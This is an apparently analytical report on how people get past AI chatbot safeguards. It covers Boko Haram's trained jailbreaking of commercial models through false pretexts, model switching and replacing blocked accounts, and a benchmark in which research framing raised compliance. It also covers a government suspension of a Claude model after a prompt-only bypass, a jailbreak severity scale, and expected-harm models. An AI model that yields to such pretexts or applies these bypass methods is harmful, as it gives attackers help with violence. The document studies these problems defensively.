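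Before Juelich's interviews, researchers had mostly studied what militants post online, much of which is propaganda. In December 2025 a former CIA agent told Fortune that militant groups still saw the more sophisticated uses of AI as "aspirational". The interviews suggest that this view was already out of date. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and she told France 24 in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* that it took a lot of trust to get people to talk. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what he had begun to find in his own work.

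According to former members of the ISIS-aligned faction, foreign operatives visited several times between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the trainers' laptops came with encryption software and VPNs, which hide a user's location. The trainers also helped with accounts and paid subscriptions, taught commanders how to word requests and jailbreak the models, and gave further help when a model refused. Members of the rival faction said they had received training through other contacts.

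Both factions then set up dedicated AI teams. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts these at five to 20 people, while one former commander described a unit of 23. Ordinary fighters generally had no access to the chatbots. They sent their questions to a commander or the AI team, who asked a chatbot and passed the answer back.

The teams used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The chatbots sometimes refused to help, but former members described the refusals as manageable. Trained users gave innocent-sounding reasons for their requests, tried another model if one refused, and switched accounts if a provider blocked theirs. According to Juelich, quoted in ADF Magazine, users "successfully circumvented some safeguards", but it is unclear how many requests the safeguards stopped.

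These methods are all prompt-only attacks or ways of evading account checks, but they required organisation. That is the main difference between this case and the lone novice in Clymer and colleagues' threat model. A small number of trainers knew what worked and taught it to everyone else, so a commander only had to reuse their methods. When a provider blocked an account, people outside Nigeria could help replace it, so a ban that would end a novice's attempt might delay such a group by a day.

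Other extremists share what they know in less organised ways. DW describes research by Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats (unrelated to the Chinese AI company of a similar name). They saw supporters of ISIS and of right-wing groups share prompts and links to conversations, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Researchers at the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism got into a technical forum where ISIS supporters taught one another how to get round safeguards, according to Dominican Republic Post's *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), which reprints an Al Jazeera report. Neither account establishes whether anyone used the shared prompts in an attack.

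### What the group gained

The former members said they used chatbots before, during and after attacks to identify captured weapons, repair equipment and review what had gone wrong. One said the group had once sent 200 fighters into an attack and lost 60, but learned with the help of AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. Others said AI had helped them make their explosives more powerful.

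Much of this advice would not have needed a jailbreak. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* describes how fighters who had failed to cross a military trench asked AI how to jump it on motorcycles, practised, and got across in their next attack. A provider can't refuse to explain motorcycle jumps without also refusing many harmless users. Harm from that attack would count as misuse of AI, but not as the result of a weak safeguard. Juelich treats explosives as a different case, arguing that safeguards should have worked there and did not.

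It is hard to tell how much the advice helped, even where a safeguard failed. HSToday notes that the study doesn't measure how much Boko Haram's capabilities improved or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. ASIS International quotes a stronger passage that says several improvements together "enabled complex operations" such as coordinated drone attacks. The interviews could be evidence that AI contributed to such operations, but they can't separate its effect from the effects of everything else the group was learning.

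The foreign trainers make this separation especially hard. Juelich thinks that AI skills spread through the same contacts that have long carried knowledge of weapons, drones and tactics. If bombs became more powerful after these contacts arrived, part of the improvement may have come from their teaching and part from practice. Former members might then give AI too much of the credit. They could also have forgotten failures or exaggerated successes, as people often do when recalling events from years before.

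Google disputes that its model gave dangerous help. A company spokesman told The New York Times (*How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*) that Google's experts had reviewed the work and found the answers "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". If so, the group may have obtained answers that violated Google's policies without gaining much from them.

Google's reply covers only Gemini, one of six products the group used. Whether an answer is detailed enough also depends on the reader. Former members told Juelich that bomb-makers kept laptops beside them and asked a chatbot whenever they ran into a problem. A short answer that would be useless to a novice might be all an experienced bomb-maker needed. But an experienced bomb-maker would also be better able to solve the problem without AI, so the gain could still be small.

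The other companies described their safeguards without addressing particular answers. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026) that its models are trained to refuse requests about weapons and violence, and that it can disable accounts and block related ones. Anthropic said it uses automated safeguards and specialist teams to find and stop dangerous activity.

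The evidence is also fairly old. Most of the accounts cover 2023 and 2024, and the latest reaches mid-2025. AI companies say their safeguards have improved since then. ASIS International calls this debatable and points to a report by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which found that companies' safety commitments had mostly weakened since 2025. But a grade for commitments doesn't measure whether a jailbreak still works.

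FAR.AI's leaderboard is more direct evidence, and it supports both sides. Boko Haram's methods would probably work less well against Claude and ChatGPT now, but the group could switch to Grok or Gemini. Juelich similarly told the Washington Examiner, "We are only as strong as the weakest one."

Her findings also fit the sceptical view that AI will change terrorism slowly. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that militants will rely on widely available tools and that the result will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Boko Haram used chatbots to get better at the kinds of attack it was already carrying out. Some former members were open to using weapons that could cause mass casualties, but the chatbot uses they described were conventional.

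### How readily current models help

The interviews cannot show how often a model would help someone making similar requests in 2026. Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure this with a benchmark, presented in *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026). The organisation sent almost 2,500 prompts, based on real terrorist uses, to 27 leading models. It sent each prompt once, in English, with no follow-up.

The models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they began with a refusal and then supplied the content. A judge that only searched for refusal phrases would have counted those answers as safe. Tech Against Terrorism considered around a third of all responses to give usable help beyond what a web search easily finds.

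Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the researchers presented an identical request as research. Claiming a research purpose is about the easiest attack possible, since it takes only a few extra words and no knowledge of AI. It also resembles what Boko Haram's trained users said they did.

The increase doesn't necessarily mean that the models failed to detect the danger. Many people who ask about terrorism really are researchers, and a model can reasonably give them some information that it would refuse to someone who announced a plan to hurt people. But a model can't check whether a user is a researcher, so for the most dangerous information, a safeguard that depends on the user's honesty will stop only people who admit that they intend harm.

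Models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but only roughly a third of those about improvised chemical weapons, edged weapons and buying firearms. Developers seem to have concentrated on the best-known danger. This is a weakness under any threat model based on ordinary attackers, who often choose knives and guns because they are easy to get. But the uplift for these weapons is probably smaller, because few people need detailed advice to use a knife.

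Two open-weight models with their trained refusals removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. These rates don't measure how good the answers were. A small altered model may answer every question but get many wrong, while a leading model that complies less often may give better help when it does.

Most of the 27 models tested were open-weight, so the overall averages don't describe the chatbots that most people use. Anthropic's Claude was among the safest, along with the open-weight Falcon3, and two models from the French company Mistral did worst among those that still had their safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism considers its results a minimum, because it tried no follow-up questions and covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on its list. That seems right for compliance, since persistent users can usually get more than a single question yields. It is less clear for uplift, because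 the benchmark graded the models' text and did not test whether it helped anyone do more. The laboratory trial suggests that good written help may improve a novice's results only slightly.

### Plots and attacks linked to chatbots

Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a record of real incidents. By July 2026 it contained more than 30 public cases of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence in which AI had served as an "operational assistant". The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

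McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a cell aligned with Al Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. This connects a chatbot with a real attack more closely than any test can. But the research could have been anything from general reading to instructions that the cell followed. The report also doesn't mention a jailbreak, so the cell might have asked questions that ChatGPT answers for everyone.

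The same uncertainty applies to the total of 70 deaths. It is a count of deaths in attacks where somebody used AI, and AI may have helped to cause far fewer. Estimating how many would require knowing what the attackers asked, whether they followed the answers, and what they would have done without them. Even in a well-documented case, investigators can usually establish only the first two.

The number of known cases appears to be growing. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) describes a review by the researchers Broekaert and Webber, who found that documented plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly in 2025. Attackers used the tools to learn faster, plan and get step-by-step guidance. But by then more people in general were using chatbots, and investigators had become more likely to check suspects' devices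 for chatbot use. Some increase was therefore likely even if AI had not made anyone more willing or able to attack.

### Which attacks come to light

Almost all the workarounds in these accounts are simple. People lied about their purpose, copied prompts from others or moved to another product. This fits the earlier evidence that most attackers have no reason to run a gradient-based search. But these cases do not show that nobody has used one to cause harm, because some kinds of attack are more likely to be discovered than others.

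Interviews are limited to what former members remember and understand. A commander who pasted in text from a trainer might not know whether a person or a computer had written it. Police records mostly cover people who carelessly left conversations on their phones or in their accounts. Careful attackers, who are also more likely to have technical skill, would appear in these records less often.

Providers also can't see what people do with downloaded models, such as running a gradient-based search or talking to an altered copy. Known cases therefore probably understate the use of downloaded models more than the use of hosted chatbots.

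Even for hosted models, no single organisation sees all the evidence. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that companies may notice suspicious users, intelligence agencies may have secret reports, and researchers may learn more from interviews. She has proposed a centre where officials and company representatives could combine this information. It could match a conversation a company had flagged with what the user later did, which would allow a better estimate of harm than either record alone.

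Until then, defenders have to work with counts of known cases, which have two kinds of error. The counts leave out attackers who avoided detection, so they underestimate how often people misuse models. They also include attackers who would have done just as much damage with a search engine, so they can overestimate how much harm the models caused. Counting more incidents would correct the first error but not the second.

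## How serious is a simple bypass? The suspension of Claude Fable 5

An attack can be easy and still give the attacker almost nothing. In June 2026 the US government treated a simple prompt-only attack on Claude Fable 5 as a threat to national security, and Anthropic took the model offline worldwide for almost three weeks. Anthropic says, mainly on the basis of its own tests, that weaker models could find the same software flaws without any bypass. If so, the attack gave criminals nothing new.

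### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. In the month before, it had doubled the number of staff working on cybersecurity safeguards. The US government, UK AISI and private testers had also helped it attack those safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who says that Anthropic told the government about the planned release several times and that the government did not object.

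Anthropic says none of these testers found a universal jailbreak, but they did find weaknesses. UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS that cites Anthropic's own safety document for the release. This result is consistent with Anthropic's statement if the jailbreak unlocked only a narrow range of behaviour.

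On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether they had found bypasses of their own. CNAS mentions reports that several companies had, while Anthropic understood that the government had been told of only one bypass.

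Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. A formal letter at 5:21 p.m. imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. According to CNAS, the government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model.

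On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety classifier.

### What the bypass produced

The most detailed outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. Anthropic gave her the Amazon report and asked for her opinion. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read the report.

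According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused their first request. They then used a prompt-only attack to get its help and manually turned its output into scripts for testing repairs, which took several steps.

On 12 June Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The later statement doesn't necessarily contradict Moussouris, because such code can test a repair by attempting the attack the repair should stop.

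Still, the exploit code makes the bypass harder to dismiss, because Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that the classifiers should block in its fuller account of Fable 5's safeguards. The company says in its defence that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its least capable models.

### The argument over the controls

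David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's science and technology council, gave the government's side in a public post on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks wrote that the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the problem. He also argued that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so a bypass that let people operate it could hardly be minor.

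The government had some reason to worry. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so only the safeguards keep Fable's users from the abilities of Mythos. An administration official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. A trick that gets minor help from Fable 5 could therefore deserve more attention than the same trick on a weaker model, because a variation of it might get much more help. That is a good reason to test the bypass quickly, and perhaps to pause access during the tests, but it doesn't show that the bypass had already unlocked anything dangerous.

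Anthropic described the bypass as narrow and said that applying the same standard to every company would halt almost all releases of leading models, since none can resist every jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the controls by fixing the bypass or pausing access.

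Many security specialists took Anthropic's side. Moussouris called the requests ordinary defensive work and warned that blocking them would make the model worse at repairing software. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls, and about 100 professionals signed it. According to Kahn (2026) in Fortune, they argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The letter listed GPT-5.5, recent Claude Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 as capable of similar work.

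The signatories' experience is good evidence of what security teams already do with AI. It is weaker evidence about this bypass because, according to Moussouris, her colleagues had not read the Amazon report. Kahn also points out that attackers could use the same process to find flaws. That is true of most tools for finding flaws, and the signatories argued that attackers already had plenty of such tools.

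The bypass may not have been the government's only reason for the suspension. Semafor, cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the bypass. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether "objective national security concerns" had driven the decision, given the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The company was suing the Pentagon at the time, though Sacks denied any connection. If other motives mattered, the suspension is a poor guide to how seriously the government would take a similar bypass of another company's model.

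### Which facts rest on Anthropic's account

Anthropic has published more about the bypass than anyone else, and some important claims have no other source.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The Commerce Department issued the export controls | Anthropic and a US official, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig |
| Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5 when officials first asked | Sacks and an unnamed official |
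| Officials gave 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat | An unnamed Anthropic source |
| The researchers used a prompt-only attack and got help with defensive work | Anthropic and Moussouris |
| Weaker models could find the same flaws | Anthropic's tests; Moussouris and the open letter make similar claims without publishing tests |
| Every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration | Anthropic alone |
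| The repair blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic's tests |
| Government testers consider the safeguards "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic's account of their view |

The comparison with weaker models matters most for judging how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models, so anyone else who had the Amazon report could check its claim. Amazon was in a good position to check it. It worked with Anthropic on the review but would not discuss its conversations with the government.

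### How the safety margin works

Anthropic calls the bypass minor because, in its view, the attack reached the "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose, but not the dangerous behaviour beyond it. The margin allows for classifier mistakes on requests near the line between harmless and dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

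Suppose a hypothetical classifier scores the danger of each request from 0 to 100, and dangerous requests score at least 70. If the developer blocks requests that score 70 or more, an attacker who can lower a score by 15 points will get some dangerous requests through. If the developer blocks requests that score 50 or more, the same attack lowers a score of 70 only to 55, so the classifier still blocks the request. The attack would work on a request that originally scored 60, but that request was probably harmless. The drawback of the lower threshold is that the classifier also blocks honest users' requests that score between 50 and 70.

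A stronger trick that lowered scores by 25 points would get some dangerous requests through despite the margin. A tester who sees only the 60-point request succeed can't tell whether the trick lowers scores by 15 points or 25 without trying it on requests that are more dangerous.

Anthropic says the Amazon technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. But the comparisons it describes tested whether other models could find the flaws that Amazon reported. They don't establish how far a variation of the technique could go with Fable 5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the model in July, which is mildly reassuring, though it tested the repaired version.

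The boundary between harmless and harmful help also depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can find, but not those that only a model like Mythos could find. This aim is sensible, but a classifier can't easily enforce it by reading a request. Two users might ask for the same check on two programs, only one of which contains a flaw that other models would miss. A classifier that reads the answer has more information, but it would still need to estimate how hard the flaw was to find.

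### What the repair cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that answers in the remaining cases may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

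The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a substantially different one. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, verified the figure, but Anthropic claims only that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were very strong.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique, but it acknowledges that the new classifier refuses more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replies that defenders do this kind of coding and debugging every day, and adds that attackers can use foreign or open-weight models. Anthropic's announcement doesn't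 include a figure for the additional refusals, so outsiders can't weigh them against the classifier's benefit.

Anthropic later relaxed the restriction at the centre of the dispute. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for flaws in source code, according to its *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September. Its classifiers still have a wide safety margin because the new model is better at hacking. They block fewer requests by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5's.

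Less than three months after the suspension, anyone could openly ask for much of the help the bypass had produced. This suggests Anthropic did not consider the help very dangerous. It doesn't prove the company was right in June, because the tools available to attackers may have improved since then.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

During the dispute, neither side could point to an agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, published in early July, scores a jailbreak on four axes:

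| Axis | What earns a high score | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Work at the level of a human expert, or help that makes experts much faster, with severe consequences | Nothing that existing tools can't already provide |
| Breadth | One technique works for many targets or kinds of attack | The technique works on only one flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | The jailbreak works on the first or second try | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries |
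| Discoverability | The technique is public, or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Capability gain measures how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's hacking ability, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker must be at using language models. A jailbreak could be very hard to operate but produce excellent exploits, or the reverse. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain score, because an attacker still needs expertise to pick out the few working results.

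Graders add the four scores and convert the total into a level:

- CJS-0: none, or "informational"
- CJS-1: low
- CJS-2: medium
- CJS-3: high
- CJS-4: critical

Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops at level 0, however easy the jailbreak is to find or use. Anthropic's examples of the extremes are a public prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, at level 4, and a basic database attack found in common tutorials, at level 0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

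Graders can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it because a single output is very dangerous, because the developer has no quick way to stop the jailbreak, or because the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another known weakness.

### How Log4Shell changes level

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. In Anthropic's hypothetical, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to identify the flaw at that time, when no other tool or model could. The jailbreak would be severe because it would give an attacker something extremely valuable.

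In another version of the example, somebody uses a jailbreak to find the same flaw today. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak adds no capability and is at level 0. The model does the same thing in both versions, but other available tools have improved.

The 2021 case also shows why graders may need to raise a level when the output is especially dangerous. If the technique could find only Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth, and if its discoverer kept the technique secret, it would score zero for discoverability too. The total might then be modest even though the flaw threatened computers around the world.

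Under the zero rule, a small disagreement about capability gain could greatly change the level assigned to the Amazon bypass. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did, the capability gain was zero and the bypass belongs at level 0. If Fable 5 did even slightly better than existing tools, the other three scores would count. The technique was simple to use, and press coverage had made it public within days, so it would score highly for ease of weaponization and discoverability.

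### What the scale leaves out

Jailbreaks that take less effort score higher on ease of weaponization and discoverability, so the scale does give weight to low-effort attacks. Both scores also roughly indicate how many people could use a jailbreak. But no axis measures how many people are likely to use it, and the top score for capability gain goes to jailbreaks that produce expert work or make experts faster.

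Suppose one jailbreak makes 20 expert hackers much faster, while another lets 20,000 beginners carry out attacks that experts find easy. The first could get the top score for capability gain and the second probably couldn't, even though it might do more total harm. The scores for ease and discoverability might partly correct for this, but only by chance, because graders never estimate the size of either group.

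CNAS comes closer with its "diffusion" axis, which measures how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak. The levels range from jailbreaks limited to a single sophisticated team to prompts published openly. But even this axis counts people who could use the jailbreak, and most of them do not want to attack anyone. The other axes cover how many requests the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the content is, and whether the jailbreak lasts for one exchange, a conversation or a long task the model performs by itself.

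The length of the task matters because the same jailbreak can have very different effects in different products. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer-service chatbot with a model that can act on a company's live computer systems. It recommends considering what the model can access and do, which Anthropic's four axes don't measure directly.

Resilient Cyber bases this advice on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, many organisations used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first, even though a score doesn't show whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected computer. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced CVSS as the basis for its instructions to federal agencies. A jailbreak scale could be misused in the same way if companies or governments treat its levels as a complete measure of risk.

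Measuring capability gain against other models also creates a problem when several companies' products have similar weaknesses. Each company could point to the others' products and say that a jailbreak of its own adds nothing. That might be true of each jailbreak separately, but together they give attackers a wide choice of capable models. The comparison makes sense for deciding whether to suspend one product, because attackers could switch to another, but it is less suitable for deciding whether the industry as a whole has become more dangerous.

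Who scores a jailbreak may matter as much as which axes are used. Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer can assess jailbreaks of its own model, and it has a commercial reason to find little capability gain. The rule against lowering a level doesn't prevent low initial scores, because it applies only after the developer has set them. Resilient Cyber compares this to software companies rating their own flaws, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. Resilient Cyber's writer is a founding member of OWASP's AI scoring project, so he isn't neutral about who should do the work.

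CNAS wants two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, to reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on models from across the industry and judge their severity. They could have checked Anthropic's claim about weaker models this way before the government acted. But a government can have reasons to exaggerate or play down a threat, as Warner suspected in this case. Publishing the severity scores and the reasons for them would help with both problems, as long as the reports left out the working attack.

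Anthropic published the scale as an early draft, but by September it was using similar language about its own products. In the system card for Fable 5.1, it reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". This doesn't rule out a jailbreak of high severity.

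## How much weight should cheap attacks get in a threat model?

A cheap attack should get weight in proportion to the extra harm people would do with it, which depends on how many people can afford the attack and how much damage each could do. Raising the attack's cost can stop nearly everyone who might use it and still prevent less than half of the expected harm, because the few who remain may be the most dangerous. Raising the cost may prevent no harm if attackers can switch to an equally capable model that is still cheap to break.

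### Adding up the harm

Expected harm is the average amount of harm over all the ways a year might turn out. A defender can estimate it by dividing possible attackers into groups, multiplying four quantities for each group and adding up the results:

expected harm = sum over groups of (number of people × chance that they try × chance that their means cover the attack's cost × harm if they succeed)

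Success here means getting past the safeguards. Many people who do that will fail at a later step, so the last quantity has to be an average that includes them. It should also count only additional harm, which is the harm people do with the model minus the harm they would have done without it.

The example below is invented except for the two costs, which match FAR.AI's headline figures for the weakest and best-defended models it tested. For simplicity, everyone in the example attempts an attack, and an attack requires only money.

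| People | Money each | Harm per attacker | Total harm if the attack costs $58 | Total harm if it costs $14,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100 | 1 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 100 | $10,000 | 50 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 2 | $1 million | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| **All 10,102** | | | **35,000** | **20,000** |

The higher cost stops 99.98% of the attackers but cuts expected harm by only 43%. A much smaller increase, to $101, would make the attack too expensive for the 10,000 poorest attackers and cut expected harm by 29%. Raising the cost from $101 to $10,000 would not reduce expected harm further, because no attacker in the example has a budget between those amounts.

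A richer group of attackers does more total harm than a poorer one if harm per attacker rises by a larger factor than the number of attackers falls. The $10,000 group has one-hundredth as many people as the $100 group, but each does only 50 times as much harm, so the group does less harm in total. The two people with $1 million do the most harm in total, because they are one-fiftieth as many as the $10,000 group but each does 200 times as much harm.

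Nobody knows these ratios for real attackers, and the answer depends heavily on them. A group with $1 million can hire experts, so a model may add only a tenth of the harm the group does. If the two richest attackers each added 1,000 units of harm instead of 10,000, the rise to $14,200 would cut expected harm by 88%. But most people who could attack never will. If only 1% of the poorest group tried, with everything else as in the table, the same rise would cut expected harm by 20%.

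### When attackers can switch models

If a second, equally capable model still costs $58 to break, all 10,102 attackers can afford to break it, so expected harm goes back to 35,000 and the first developer's stronger safeguards no longer reduce it. The relevant cost to an attacker is the lowest cost of breaking any model that is good enough for the job.

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* gives this as a reason to set a minimum standard for every leading model. Google DeepMind also recognises the problem. Its safety policy says its measures will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection" (noted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*).

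Strong safeguards prevent more harm when the alternative model is less capable. Suppose the $58 model lets people do only 40% as much harm. The 10,100 poorer attackers would use it and do 6,000 units of harm instead of 15,000, while the two richest would pay $14,200 for the better model. Expected harm would fall 26%, to 26,000 units. This benefit shrinks as poorly defended models catch up. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Gleave predicts that if all US developers adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which are Chinese.

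Switching to an open-weight model also takes effort, which may put some people off. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, uses the rule that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort a plot requires doubles. He argues that switching and learning to remove the model's safeguards is enough to double that effort. If so, safeguards on the leading closed models would stop about half of the attackers who had to switch.

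That estimate of the effort seems too high for many attackers, who can download a model that someone else has altered or open an account with a less careful provider. Even Noam Schwartz, who runs the company Klempner works for, considers it easy to remove a model's refusals.

Klempner's rule is more useful for comparing different kinds of crime, because it concerns the effort of the whole plot. If stronger safeguards raise the time a jailbreak takes from one hour to ten, a project that needs 200 hours of other work goes from 201 hours to 210, and by Klempner's rule only about 4% of attackers give up. A fraud that needs two hours of other work goes from three hours to twelve, which is two doublings, so three quarters give up. The same safeguard could therefore deter most casual criminals and hardly affect someone who has already committed months to a plot.

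### Reasons to give cheap attacks more weight

Cheap attacks may account for most of the total harm because so many people can carry them out. Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm for ten kinds of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the chance that each succeeds and the harm per success. They then subtract the harm that would happen without AI.

One estimate is that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would add about $67.9 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it through a public developer interface. About 73% of this would come from the two least skilled of five attacker tiers, who mostly send fraudulent emails and use ready-made malware.

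The 73% is weak evidence, because Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for each kind of attack so that they would add up to an outside estimate of global cybercrime, $500 billion a year with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe the dominance of low-skill attackers as a modelling choice, not a finding. They also leave out AI's benefits to defenders, who already use it against fraudulent email and common malware. If those benefits cancelled three quarters of the harm from the two lowest tiers, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, and those tiers would account for about 40% of it.

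Cheap attacks also spread quickly. In the invented example, a cost of $14,200 protects the public only if nobody who pays it shares the jailbreak. If someone posts a working jailbreak online, all 10,102 attackers can use it, and expected harm returns to 35,000 if it keeps working all year. If the developer blocks it after a month, and attacks happen evenly through the year, expected harm is 21,250.

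Rich and skilled attackers can use cheap attacks too, and have no reason to spend more than they need to. Boko Haram had foreign trainers and still relied mainly on simple methods. A threat model that includes cheap attacks only by amateurs will therefore underestimate the harm these attacks do.

### Reasons to give them less weight

Unskilled attackers often fail after they get past the safeguards. A plot usually has several steps that must all succeed, so its chance of success is the product of each step's chance, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If four steps have chances of 20%, 10%, 10% and 20%, the plot has a 0.04% chance of success. A model that raised the first step's chance to 80% would raise the plot's chance to only 0.16%. Even perfect help with that step would make the plot only five times as likely to succeed.

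Anterola and colleagues apply this reasoning to biological weapons. Language models mainly provide information, which helps most with planning. Other stages require materials, equipment or practical skill. While those stages remain difficult, even a very large improvement in planning may not make the whole attack much more likely. In the laboratory trial, most novices failed with or without a model, which fits this argument.

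However, a small chance of success can still matter when many people try and each success is very harmful. In the four-step example, 10,000 attempts would produce about four successes without the model's help and 16 with it. Attackers may also have more than one way past a difficult step. With two independent routes that each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Anterola and colleagues warn that assuming such a step has only one route makes an attack look less likely than it is.

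Models may also help with the later steps. Klempner argues that a model, unlike a manual, may be able to explain why someone's experiment has failed, and that this help keeps people going who would otherwise have given up.

Another reason to give these attacks less weight is that publicity about a jailbreak reaches the developer as well as attackers, so the jailbreak may not work for long on a hosted model.

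Skilled groups may also do most of the worst harm. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if defenders prevented all the additional harm from the two lowest tiers, the three higher tiers would still add about $18 billion a year. This figure depends on the same uncertain assumptions as the total, but it illustrates the problem in the invented example, where stopping everyone who relied on the cheap attack would leave more than half of the harm.

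Cheap attacks probably deserve different weight for different kinds of harm. They probably deserve most of the weight for online fraud and simple hacking, where many people could attack, each success does limited damage, and the model can do much of the work. For weapons that could kill thousands, few people could complete the later steps, so defenders should worry more about what a capable group would achieve after weeks of effort. Gleave notes that people who build ransomware are not usually the people who build bombs, which is a good reason to do a separate calculation for each kind of harm.

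### Jailbreaks that attackers may be holding back

Defenders may also underestimate skilled attackers because the best jailbreaks have not appeared yet. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that an attacker who finds a strong jailbreak may do better to save it for a more capable model, because using the jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and block it.

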